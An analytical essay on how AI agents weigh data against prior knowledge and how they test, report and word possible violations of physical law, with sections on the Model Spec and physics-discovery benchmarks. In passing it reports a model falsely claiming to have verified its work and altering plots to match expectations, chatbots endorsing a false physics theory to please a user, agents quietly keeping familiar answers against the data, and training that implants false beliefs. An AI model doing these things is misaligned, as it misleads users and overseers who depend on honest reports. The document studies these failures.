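In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested newer models with a method that does not rely on reading the agent's reasoning. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, each with a data file that supports the correct answer. They made one version of each file without the supporting evidence and another in which the evidence pointed to a different option. An agent that bases its answer on the data should respond to both changes.

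The agents used Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. They scored 95% with the original data and 83% with no data at all, so they could answer most of the questions from prior knowledge. After Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the agents still got 77% of the credit. They reported that the data were insufficient to answer the question in only 35% of these runs, and in 84% of those they gave the original answer anyway. When the evidence supported a different option, the agents chose that option in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

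In one example, the question was which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted the correct answer, PECAM1, from the file. Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing but chose it anyway, as "the only option left".

This is partly because the format made the agents choose one of the options. When Zhang and Li added an "insufficient data" option, the credit after removal fell by more than half. But the added option did not help when the evidence pointed to a different answer.

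To find out whether prior knowledge was competing with the data, the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data hardly changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names. They had been able to read the data with the real names too, but often kept the answer they already knew when the data contradicted it.

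When Zhang and Li compared runs on the reversed data, the run that ignored the data outscored the run that followed it nearly nine times out of ten. Developers who trained agents on such scores would teach them the conformist failure.

### When it is rational to distrust the data

An agent that keeps a well-known answer when a file contradicts it may be right. Suppose the chance that PECAM1 does not mark these cells is one in 10,000, and one file in a hundred has mixed-up gene labels that would make it look that way. The contradictory file has a likelihood ratio of at most 100 against PECAM1. This raises the chance that PECAM1 is the wrong marker to only about 1%, so mixed-up labels are by far the more likely explanation. In the test, that explanation was correct, because Zhang and Li had swapped the values themselves. The same reasoning applies when a balance shows a thrust from a sealed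 cavity.

This defence applies to few of the runs. Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology, but most of the agents that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. If such distrust explained their answers, the agents would also have been much more willing to accept reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types. They followed those in 67% of runs, only slightly more often than the 61% for all reversals.

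The agents did show some sign of doubt. Each had to state separately how well the data supported its answer, and agents claimed full support in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the data. A person who read only the answer and its explanation would usually have missed the problem.

An agent that distrusts a reading for good reasons can keep its answer and still report the reading. If it reports that a cavity produces no thrust but leaves out the 2 millinewtons measured on the balance, nobody can look for the cause, which is usually something like warm air or a power cable but in rare cases is a real effect.

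### Whether one cause explains both failures

Both failures could result from giving evidence too little weight. Bayes' rule adds the logarithms of the prior odds and the likelihood ratio. A rough description of what a model does could be

log(final odds) = a × log(prior odds) + w × log(likelihood ratio) + s

where a is the weight that the model gives to what it already knows, w is the weight that it gives to new evidence, and s is the pull of what the user seems to want. A perfect reasoner would have a = w = 1 and s = 0. If w is close to zero, the answer depends on prior knowledge and on the user, whatever the data show. A model with a strong s will endorse ChronoDrive, and a model with a strong a will keep PECAM1.

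Models agreed with false theorems more often when they could not solve the original problem, and so had little evidence of their own against the user's claim. In one project, Claude altered plots to match expectations and also gave in when Schwartz pressed it.

But a low w cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4o's training data surely included a great deal about relativity, so the prior odds against ChronoDrive were enormous. A model that merely ignored new evidence would have rejected the theory at once. To endorse it, ChatGPT also had to give too little weight to its prior knowledge, or too much to what Irwin hoped to hear. The agents in Zhang and Li's test instead relied too heavily on prior knowledge. The experiment with hidden gene names also suggests that w is not a fixed property of a model, because the same agents followed the data almost every time once they had no familiar answer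 to rely on.

Making models change their minds more readily would not be enough either. *SycoBench-600* (2026) tested seven widely used assistants on 600 multiple-choice items. Users expressed doubt, appealed to authority or suggested a wrong answer, and the paper also measured whether the assistants accepted correct suggestions and resisted incorrect ones. Assistants that were willing to change their answers could not necessarily tell good corrections from bad ones. A model with a large s and a small w will revise its answers often and for the wrong reasons.

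Both failures most likely share a weakness in using evidence, with the pull of approval leading models to endorse false breakthroughs and prior knowledge leading them to explain away real discrepancies. If so, making a model less eager to please would reduce false endorsements but do little for the agents that kept choosing PECAM1. A direct test would give one model the same data many times, separately varying how familiar the accepted answer is and which answer the user hopes for. None of these studies varied both.

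## When to report a likely error or a possible discovery, and in what words

Deciding whether to report a doubtful result is separate from deciding whether to believe it. The decision to report depends on how serious each possible mistake would be, as well as on how likely the effect is to be real.

### A threshold for each action

Let p be the probability that an effect is real. F is the cost of taking an action if the effect is false, and M is the cost of not taking it if the effect is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and not acting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is better when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which is the same as

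p > F / (F + M)

The TRIAGE system uses this rule only to decide whether to revise a principle. The rule works equally well for smaller steps, each of which has its own threshold because its downsides are different.

Suppose a model analyses readings from a thrust balance, starting with a prior probability of one in a billion that the thrust is real. The first analysis raises the probability to about 9 in 100 million, and four independent checks raise it to about 9 in 10,000. Suppose also that a real thruster would be worth $10 billion, and that people would overlook it unless the model mentioned it, checked it or had it measured again.

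| Action | F | M | Threshold | Worth it after the first analysis? | Worth it after four independent checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the discrepancy | $1 | $10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Run further checks | $100 | $10 billion | 1 in 100 million | Yes | Yes |
| Ask a laboratory to repeat the measurement | $100,000 | $10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | No | Yes |
| Claim a discovery | $10 million | $100,000 | 99% | No | No |

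M is much smaller for a claim because a laboratory can repeat the measurement without anyone claiming a discovery, so a cautious report loses little. A false claim can waste years of other people's work, as cold fusion did. An hour of an expert's time, at $200, costs far less than a new measurement. The threshold for requesting that hour is 1 in 50 million, so on these figures the model could ask straight away.

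The rule understates the case for mentioning the discrepancy. If the thrust is not real, the readings or the analysis contain a fault, and the engineer needs to know that too. The main risk is that people stop reading because an agent reports every rounding difference. To avoid this, the agent can put a conflict with a conservation law at the top of its report and leave the small differences in a log.

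The $100,000 laboratory test is worth its cost only if the four checks are independent. If they share the calibration error described earlier, the probability stays below 9 in 10 million, which is too low to justify the test.

A user can make almost any action look worthwhile by exaggerating M. If the thruster were worth $10 trillion, the threshold for the laboratory test would fall to 1 in 100 million, and the first analysis would justify the test. M should include only what people would lose if nobody acted now. Several laboratories have already tested cavities like this one, so people would lose much less than the full value of a thruster by skipping another test. The prior is also uncertain by a factor of ten or more. If an error that large would reverse an expensive decision, the model should explain this and let a person decide.

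The same rule allows a model to make much bolder reports about less secure laws. After one analysis, it can be 83% probable that a rule for metals fails in a new compound. If a false claim does nine times as much harm as a delayed one, the threshold for claiming the failure is 90%, and one more independent check with the same result would raise the probability to 98%.

### How much checking is worth it

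Checking costs less than one might expect, because a false result usually fails early. Suppose each check costs $100 and a false result passes it one time in ten. A real effect goes through all four checks, which cost $400. A false one costs on average

$100 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001) ≈ $111

because the model stops at the first failure. Running the same analysis again is a worse bargain. If a false result survives each rerun 71% of the time, as in the earlier example, up to four reruns cost about $257 on average, and a quarter of the false results survive them all.

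After a failed check, the model knows that the result is wrong but may not know why. It should keep looking for the cause if something else depends on the faulty step. If the engineer only wants the thrust of a sealed cavity, the theorem already gives zero. But if the engineer also plans to use the program for a cavity with an opening, somebody has to find the bug first.

If a result keeps passing checks, the model should stop testing and report the result when every remaining check relies on the same data or code as the earlier ones, or when the next useful step needs equipment it does not have. The result is then unexplained, and other people can do more with it than the model can.

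### Perpetual motion and the refusal to look

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines or solutions to three old geometry problems: doubling the cube, trisecting an angle and squaring the circle. The Academy considered perpetual motion absolutely impossible. It said the search had ruined more than one family, and that mechanics who could have done useful work had wasted their money and talent on it.

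The Academy decided this decades before physicists formulated the general law of conservation of energy, and before mathematicians proved that the three constructions are impossible with ruler and compass. It had long been receiving worthless submissions, and nobody has since shown that it missed anything.

The US Patent Office does not ordinarily require a working model, but examiners can demand one for a perpetual-motion machine, which gives the inventor a way to prove them wrong. Joseph Newman applied for a patent on a device that supposedly produced more energy than it used, and went to court when the office refused. The court appointed an expert, a former head of the Patent Office, who read the evidence and found it overwhelmingly in Newman's favour. The judge did not accept this and had the National Bureau of Standards test the device. In 1986 the bureau reported that the device put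 out less energy than it took in under every condition tested.

A model that reviews a user's theory is in the same position as that expert. It sees a file the inventor prepared, which can look convincing even if the device doesn't work. Asking for a particular measurement is usually more useful than reading another fifty pages.

One objection to blanket rules is that they depend on how a claim is labeled, so a model has to work out what the claim implies. Shawyer presented the EmDrive as a form of propulsion, but a device that produces constant thrust from constant power without expelling anything could in principle be made to produce free energy. In 2005 the US Patent Office granted a patent for a space vehicle that supposedly moves by the pressure of an "inflationary vacuum state".

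Another objection is that people may extend such rules to beliefs with much weaker support. Antoine Lavoisier and two other members of the same Academy examined a stone that people had seen fall in 1768, and concluded it had not come from the sky. Many scholars thought such falls were impossible, but they had no well-tested law to support this. In 1803 Jean-Baptiste Biot investigated a shower of stones at L'Aigle in Normandy and convinced most doubters that stones could fall from the sky. A rule against examining fallen stones would have delayed this change of view.

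The Academy also had few members and many submissions. A model can read a proposal for a few cents, so it has much less reason to refuse. But physicists still have limited time, and a model that passed every proposal on to them would recreate the Academy's problem. It makes sense for the model to read almost every proposal but pass on very few.

### What a good report contains

A report of a conflict with a physical law should include:

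- the law, and whether the case lies within its tested domain
- the size of the conflict, compared with the quantities that went into the calculation
- the checks that the model made, and those it did not make
- the most likely fault, even if this is a guess
- the probability that the effect is real, and the basis for that figure
- the evidence that would change the probability

A model can easily leave the checks it did not make out of its report. In Schwartz's project, Claude falsely reported verifying its work, which shows how much a reader depends on an honest list of what was and wasn't checked.

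Here is a good reply to the engineer who asked for the thrust of the sealed cavity:

> The thrust should be zero. My calculation gave 2 millinewtons, which would violate conservation of momentum, so it almost certainly contains a mistake, and I advise against using that figure. The forces on the end caps and on the side wall should both be about 95 millinewtons and cancel, but mine differ by about 2%. The units are right, the calculated thrust reverses when I turn the cavity round, and a cylinder gives zero, but I have not yet checked the momentum budget or tried a second method. My best guess is that I used a formula for flat end caps, although these are curved. I would put the chance that a sealed cavity like this produces thrust well below one in a million, based on the many experiments that support conservation of momentum. My calculation doesn't change that estimate, because the equations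 I used already rule out a thrust. Measurements could change it if the cavity ran on its own battery, the force reversed when the cavity did, and a second laboratory found the same thing.

This reply commits the crank failure:

> Remarkably, the cavity produces a net thrust of 2 millinewtons! The difference between its two ends seems to let the microwaves exchange momentum with the vacuum, so conservation of momentum may need an extension for closed cavities. I have checked this extensively and the result is robust. Shall I draft a paper?

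The model has invented a mechanism to justify its number. The model also doesn't list its checks, so the engineer can't tell whether any of them could have exposed the mistake.

This one commits the conformist failure:

> The net thrust is zero, as conservation of momentum requires. The forces on the end caps and on the side wall are both 95 millinewtons and cancel exactly.

The thrust is correct, but the model got it by changing a factor until the forces matched. If the engineer later cuts an opening in the cavity and reuses the program, the new thrust may be wrong, and the model hasn't warned the engineer about this.

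### OPERA's wording

The physicists who reported faster-than-light neutrinos in September 2011 wrote with restraint. They called their paper a measurement of the neutrino velocity, a title they could keep after they found a loose cable and corrected the result. In the abstract, they described an "anomaly" and reported that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds.

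The paper ended with a plan to look for "possible still unknown systematic effects that could explain the observed anomaly". The team then wrote, "We deliberately do not attempt any theoretical or phenomenological interpretation of the results." The physicists reported the number in full, named a fault as a possible explanation, and made no claim about relativity that they would later have to withdraw.

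The OPERA physicists did not give a probability that neutrinos really travel faster than light. A reader who saw only the 6 sigma result could easily conclude that an error was very unlikely, but the loose cable alone shifted the result by ten times the stated systematic uncertainty. Stating how often particle physics measurements disagree by more than 5 sigma would have given readers a better idea of the odds.

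Newspapers still asked whether Einstein had been wrong. People will often repeat only the first sentence of a model's report, so that sentence should be accurate by itself. The model should open with "The thrust should be zero", which is safe to repeat, rather than "I found a thrust of 2 millinewtons, although it may be an error".

### Whether a model's stated confidence is reliable

A probability in a report helps only if the model is reasonably well calibrated. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions published in 2025, asked models to state their confidence in each answer. In the original results, every model had a calibration error (roughly the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) of more than 70 percentage points. This exaggerates the problem, because the exam includes only questions that leading models had failed. The models tested are also well behind today's.

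Two other studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps, but they can both be right, because a reasoning model may be better calibrated than its predecessor and still be overconfident. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* found that reasoning models were better calibrated than similar models that answer directly in 33 of 36 comparisons. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* found that reasoning models often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong, and that longer reasoning made them more overconfident.

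Overconfidence makes the evidence for a violation look stronger than it is. Suppose a model's stated confidence in its analyses is 99%, but only 80% of them are correct. If one in ten of its errors looks like a thrust, and it reports a real thrust 90% of the time, the stated confidence implies a likelihood ratio of 900, but the true ratio is 45.

Zhang and Li's 2026 experiment with altered gene data suggests a partial remedy, which is to ask a model separately how sure it is of its answer and how well its own data support that answer. The second reply can reveal a conflict that isn't apparent from the answer.

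Nobody can test directly whether a model's "one in a million" estimate is calibrated, because that would take millions of similar claims with known outcomes. The model should calculate such an estimate from a prior, an error rate and the results of its checks, and show all three. A reader who thinks the prior is too low can then change it and recalculate.

Readers also misjudge the confidence that a model expresses. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. They overestimated it by less when the explanation's wording reflected the model's internal confidence.

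Readers can easily misunderstand a probability expressed only in words. In 1951 US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret phrases from climate reports. "Very likely" officially meant a probability above 90%, but readers interpreted it as much closer to 50%. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase.

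A model that reports a conflict with a physical law should state the probability of its result in both words and numbers, because "very unlikely" could describe a chance of 5% or one in a billion. In the thruster example, that difference decides whether a laboratory should spend $100,000.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) included several rules that bear on a conflict with a physical law:

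- On factual questions, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.
- It should not change its stance solely to agree with the user, and the facts it gives should not depend on how the user phrases the question.
- It should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding.
- Where mistakes seem likely, it should check its answer or compare several methods.
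- It should express uncertainty whenever that would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when the stakes are high.

Together these rules exclude both bad replies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that only explicit instructions can override truthfulness and objectivity. A model can therefore give a number to a novelist who asks for the thrust of a fictional engine, but a user who merely sounds excited about a real engine should get the same physics as anyone else.

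The rules are less helpful when the model's own sound result conflicts with the accepted one. A model that simply emphasised the textbook position on single-minus gluon amplitudes would have obscured a correct result. The rule against sycophancy has a similar gap. It forbids giving in to pressure, but the model still has to judge whether a user who presses a point also has a good argument.

The October 2025 version also ranks possible answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. This ranking does not determine how sure a model must be before it drops the hedge. Let G be the benefit of confidence when the answer is right, and L the harm of confidence when it is wrong. Under the threshold rule, the model should be confident if the probability that it is right exceeds L / (L + G). The threshold is 50% if L equals G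 and 99% if L is 99 times G, and the ranking is consistent with both.

The model can give zero as its answer and report the 2 millinewtons as an unexplained discrepancy in its work. This avoids a hedged wrong answer, which ranks below giving no answer. Leaving out the 2 millinewtons altogether would also avoid one, but it would break the rule against withholding information.

A physicist deciding whether to book a laboratory needs the model's uncertainty as a number. Under the October 2025 version, the model should by default express uncertainty in ordinary language and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, which makes sense for a question about colleges in Rochester but not here. This default belongs to the weakest level of rules, which context can override, so a request for an error analysis is probably enough to justify giving a percentage.

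OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would include a faster-than-light drive. On 29 October, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger reorganisation around five values. One of these, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

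In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar in practice to the old one. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A disagreement between a model's derivation and a textbook is one of those cases.

Models do not follow these rules perfectly either. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI models on 596 prompts, with another model grading the responses. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The prompts were short, everyday conversations with no agentic tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model would behave in a three-week discussion of a new theory or as an agent working overnight.

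### Research assistants

If a researcher is reading each reply, the model should report a conflict with established physical law as soon as it finds one, because the researcher can correct it quickly. The model does not have to find the error first, since the researcher may recognise it.

The model should then offer a next step and say how long it would take. For the cavity, it might propose a momentum budget, which would take a few minutes. If the researcher replies that the thrust is real, the model should ask for the reason and test it. The model may change its answer because of a new reason, such as an opening in one end of the cavity, but not because the researcher repeats the claim more firmly.

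Sometimes a researcher wants to explore what would follow if momentum were not conserved. The model can do that as long as it labels the assumption and repeats it with every result that depends on it. Otherwise a later document can present a hypothetical thrust as a calculated one.

### Agents working unattended

An unattended agent should not silently correct a violation or build on it. If the 2 millinewtons appear in task 12 of 102, the agent should save the original result, then mark and pause every later task that depends on it. It can continue with the others.

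The agent should log even a correct repair, recording the old value, the fault, the change and the checks it made afterwards. Without that record, a reviewer cannot tell a real repair from a factor the agent adjusted to make the forces cancel. The October 2025 Model Spec suggests a workable format for long reports, with the key points first and a detailed record available on request.

The agent's permissions matter more here because nobody is there to stop it. OpenAI introduced two principles for agents in September 2025: agents should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, and they should limit and disclose side effects. An agent with permission to analyse data can therefore write a report on a strange thrust reading, but it should not order a new balance or post a paper online. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version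 of the Model Spec has a new section on human oversight, under which models should make errors and risks visible.

An agent that meets an impossible result may also reasonably suspect that it is in a test, since researchers do plant faults in data. Mowshowitz quotes a rule in the new version that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. For a physics agent, the safest policy is to write the same report whether or not it thinks it is in a test. The report is the right response to a test, and it is also needed if there is no test, because someone may have to repair an instrument.

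### Users attached to a theory

Most people who bring a model a new theory of physics are curious and mentally well. They deserve an answer to the theory, including the step that fails or the measurement it contradicts. A useful reply to someone who has designed a sealed thruster might suggest one inexpensive test, such as turning the device around on the balance, and ask what result would persuade them that it doesn't work.

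The model should stop producing equations for the theory once it finds a fatal problem, because each new page makes the theory look more developed without making it more likely to be true. If the model praised the theory earlier, it should explicitly withdraw the praise.

The model doesn't have to win the argument. In one example from the October 2025 Model Spec, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model replies that the scientific consensus is otherwise but that it isn't there to persuade anyone. That reply is enough in an idle debate. If the user is about to spend their savings on a prototype, the model should also clearly point out the risk, then leave the decision to them. As Mowshowitz reads the October 2026 version, the model should likewise warn people without substituting its judgement for theirs.

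Signs of distress or mania change what the model should do first. In another example from the October 2025 version, a user who has not slept for two nights feels "closer to universal truths" and wants to fly to Iceland the next day. The recommended reply encourages the user to rest and to talk to a mental-health professional or someone they trust, and does not search for flights. More generally, OpenAI wants the model to acknowledge a person's feelings without affirming baseless beliefs or giving a diagnosis.

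The threshold rule supports suggesting rest early. If a needless suggestion does 1 unit of harm, and failing to make it to someone who is becoming ill does 100, the model should suggest rest whenever the chance of illness is above about 1%. Jacob Irwin sent ChatGPT 1,460 messages in two days, which is far more than enough to justify the suggestion. The physics in the reply should stay the same, but the model can simply say that the theory has not passed any test against a measurement and can wait until the user has slept.

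## Testing how models handle conflicts with physical law

Developers need a way to test whether a model follows these rules. Real conflicts with physical law make poor test cases, because nearly all of them are errors and nobody knows the answer to the rest. Researchers therefore create artificial conflicts, for example by changing the laws of a simulated world or by training a model only on old books.

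### What a fair test has to measure

A model can mishandle a conflict at four points. It may not notice the conflict. It may notice it but misidentify the cause, such as by blaming the law when the real error is in a unit. It may identify the right cause but with far too much or too little confidence. Or it may do all of this correctly but leave the conflict out of its report. A single score doesn't show which of these failures occurred, so a fair test should measure them separately.

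The test also needs both real and spurious effects. If 95 of 100 cases are errors, a model that calls everything an error gets 95% without reading them. If 95 are discoveries, a model that believes everything does equally well. A better measure is

score = share of real effects accepted − share of spurious effects accepted

A model that accepts every effect or none scores zero, whatever the mix of real and spurious effects. A model that accepts 80% of the real effects and 10% of the spurious ones scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

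Real and spurious cases should also look alike at first. If all the spurious cases have messy data and all the real ones have clean data, a model can pass the test just by checking how clean the data is.

### LongChang

LongChang tests whether models notice a broken physical law without being prompted to look for one. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues put 12 models in a simulated room with coloured balls, boxes and sometimes floor tiles. A model can push, throw or hold objects, wait, and build apparatus such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. The instructions begin "Explore freely and report what you learn" and do not mention unusual physics. After at most 100 turns, the model writes a report that cites the turns supporting each conclusion.

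One of the 15 scenes follows ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 changes a single law. In one of those, heavier objects fall more slowly, so a ball four times as heavy has half the acceleration. In another, gravity grows and shrinks by 30% every six seconds. In Scene 15, a red ball accelerates northwards with no opposite reaction, which violates conservation of momentum just as a self-accelerating cavity would. Any push or throw in that room switches the force off for ten seconds.

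A discovery counts only if the report states the law correctly, including the objects and conditions it applies to, and the recorded experiments support everything the report claims. Another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judged both by comparing each report with the hidden law and the full record of the run. The published percentages imply three runs per scene, or 42 runs with altered laws and three with ordinary physics for each model.

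| Model | Law correct | Report supported | Both (discovery) | Ordinary-physics reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 2 of 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 3 of 3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 1 of 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 3 of 3 |
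| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 9.5% | 0% | 0 of 3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 2.4% | 0% | 1 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 of 3 |

GPT-6-Astra made seven discoveries in 42 runs, and the other 11 models made none. In most of its failed runs, Astra's findings were incomplete rather than wrong. For example, in a scene where red balls attract one another, it showed that the balls it tested attract one another, but not how the force depends on distance or whether it affects other red balls. A physicist could build on these partial findings. Claude Opus 5 identified the right law almost as often as Astra, but none of its reports passed the evidence check, so a physicist would have to repeat its experiments.

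The evidence check may exaggerate this difference. A single unsupported claim is enough to fail a report, and Opus probably had more to make claims about because it explored for 86 turns on average, compared with Astra's 39. The judge also came from OpenAI, as did the two models with the best-supported reports. Those models may have been more careful, but the judge may have favoured a familiar style, and no human graded the reports.

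Two runs of Scene 15 show that noticing an anomaly involves stopping to investigate it. Astra was holding a blue ball for a planned collision test when the red ball began to move by itself. It postponed the test, measured the delay before the red ball restarted, checked whether pushing the blue ball also reset the delay, and worked out the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its original plan.

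Astra could also design an experiment to separate two explanations. In Scene 12, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. Either the balls had swapped colours, or each had flipped to the other colour. Astra then collided two red balls, which should stay red if balls swap and turn blue if they flip. They stayed red, which fits the swapping explanation.

The ordinary scene shows which models report new laws where there are none. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on this scene (36.1%) because they claimed an altered law or gave an unsupported explanation of ordinary physics. DeepSeek-Flash pushed a ball on and off a grey tile, saw that it travelled farther on the tile, and concluded that the tile had less friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, and its starting speed could explain the difference.

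This control is much too small to measure how often any one model raises a false alarm. A model that passes all three ordinary runs could still raise false alarms up to 63% of the time. LongChang also has 14 altered scenes for each ordinary one, which is nearly the reverse of the mix in real physics, where almost every apparent violation is spurious.

Yang and colleagues then told Astra to look for laws, warned it that there might be rules beyond ordinary physics "or none", and gave it a clue about the scene. Discoveries rose from 7 to 12 of 42 runs (16.7% to 28.6%). The clue alone may not explain the increase, because all three changes came at once and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Even with the clue, Astra missed the full law in 29 runs, so noticing that something is odd is only part of the difficulty.

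Raising the turn limit from 100 to 500 did not help, because Astra still stopped after about 40 turns. When it could not build apparatus, it made two discoveries instead of seven. Yang and colleagues also had a model design three harder scenes based on a mistake that Astra had made and corrected in Scene 15. Astra discovered none of the laws in these scenes.

### Tests that tell the model to look

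In other tests, researchers tell the model that there is a law to find, so the tests measure how well it investigates a conflict but not whether it notices one. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 22 simulated worlds of moving particles and told them that the laws might differ from ours. Some worlds contain invisible particles, extra dimensions or a force that periodically reverses. The model places test particles, receives slightly noisy measurements of their paths, and after several rounds submits an explanation and a program that predicts new paths.

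To pass, the program's squared error must be below 10% of the variance of the paths, and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1 on a rubric written by experts. Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 26.4% of the worlds in a single attempt and on 50% at least once in five attempts. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 21.7% and 36.4%. The five-attempt figures overstate how useful the models would be to a physicist, who would still have to find out which of five different laws was right.

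GPT-5.5's programs predicted the paths more accurately than Claude's, but its explanations were slightly worse. After four rounds, its predictions kept improving but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a habit of choosing a law early and then adjusting the numbers in it. A wrong law can still fit the data, as Asaph Hall's modified law of gravity did when it matched Mercury's orbit.

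Wiemann and colleagues also describe two earlier tests. NewtonBench has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each based on an altered version of a known law. The best models solved about 30% of the complex tasks, and even slight noise halved their performance. PhysGym has 97 problems and varies how much background knowledge the model receives, so researchers can separate what a model finds out from what it already knew. In both tests, the model is given the relevant quantities at the start, whereas in real research somebody first has to work out which quantities matter.

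In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) replaced numerical data with descriptions in everyday language. In the first world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, so a block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops when they let go. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and flames rise to their natural place. In the third, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second.

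Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts per world. They had to infer the rules, state them precisely, predict new cases and then review their own work. Each stage took place in a new session that contained only the written answers from earlier stages. The models succeeded in 6 of 15 attempts in each of the first two worlds and in none of the 15 in the third.

Many failures came from models reverting to familiar physics. In the first world, Gemini inferred ordinary Newtonian mechanics in four of its five attempts, although the observations contradicted it. In the third world, the models never got the direction of a change wrong, but they missed 23 of 60 numerical predictions, most often because they assumed that energy was the quantity shrinking by 1% per second.

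A weight on a spring shows how large this error can be. A 10-centimetre swing that shrinks by 1% per second is 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds. If the energy shrinks by 1% per second instead, the swing is still 6 centimetres after the same time, because energy is proportional to the square of the swing. A model that makes this mistake has described the new law correctly but used the old one in its calculation.

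The models were also poor at reviewing their own work. In 22 of the 30 attempts with an error in the first three stages, the model's review reported none. This weakness appeared in all three worlds, but the differences between models are uncertain because each model made five attempts per world.

| Test | What the model knows at the start | Size | Best model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongChang | Nothing about altered laws | 14 altered scenes, 1 ordinary | 16.7% of runs |
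| DiscoverPhysics | Laws may differ from ours | 22 worlds | 26.4% in one attempt |
| NewtonBench | There is a law to find, and which quantities matter | 324 tasks | About 30% of complex tasks |
| Zhang's parallel worlds | There are rules to find | 3 worlds | 6 of 15 attempts |

These results are not directly comparable because the tests used different models and standards for success. DiscoverPhysics and Zhang's study also used models that their developers have since replaced with stronger ones.

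### Whether behaviour in a simulation carries over

A model has good reason to accept a new law more readily in a simulated room than in a laboratory. A programmer can make a simulated ball follow any law, so a model might reasonably start with a one in ten probability that some law has been altered. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 90 then raises that probability to 91%. For a self-accelerating cavity in a real laboratory, with a prior of one in a billion, the same likelihood ratio gives a probability of only about 9 in 100 million. A model may therefore be reasoning correctly if it reports a new law in the simulation but suspects a faulty balance in the laboratory.

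LongChang measures distance in "bricks" and time in "counts", so a model could easily guess that the room is artificial. A high score would therefore show that the model can notice an effect, compare explanations and support its claims, which should also be useful in a laboratory. It would not show how much evidence the model would need before rejecting conservation of momentum in the real world.

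One way to find out is to give a model the same readings with two cover stories. In one, they come from a simulation that may have altered laws. In the other, they come from a laboratory balance. The tester asks for the probability of a real violation before and after the model sees the readings, and calculates the likelihood ratio that the answers imply:

implied ratio = odds afterwards / odds before

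Suppose the model's probability rises from 10% to 90% in the simulation and from one in a million to 50% in the laboratory. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 81 and about a million. The second ratio should be no higher than the first, because a real balance can go wrong in more ways than a simulated one. A model that gives these answers has probably used 50% to mean "I don't know" and ignored its own prior.

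### Implanting a false law

Researchers can also change what a model believes about the world instead of changing the world itself. In 2025 Stewart Slocum and colleagues studied how deeply models believe facts that developers implant through further training. When they trained models on many artificial documents that treated a false statement as true, the models often used it to answer related questions and defended it when challenged. Implanted beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were more brittle.

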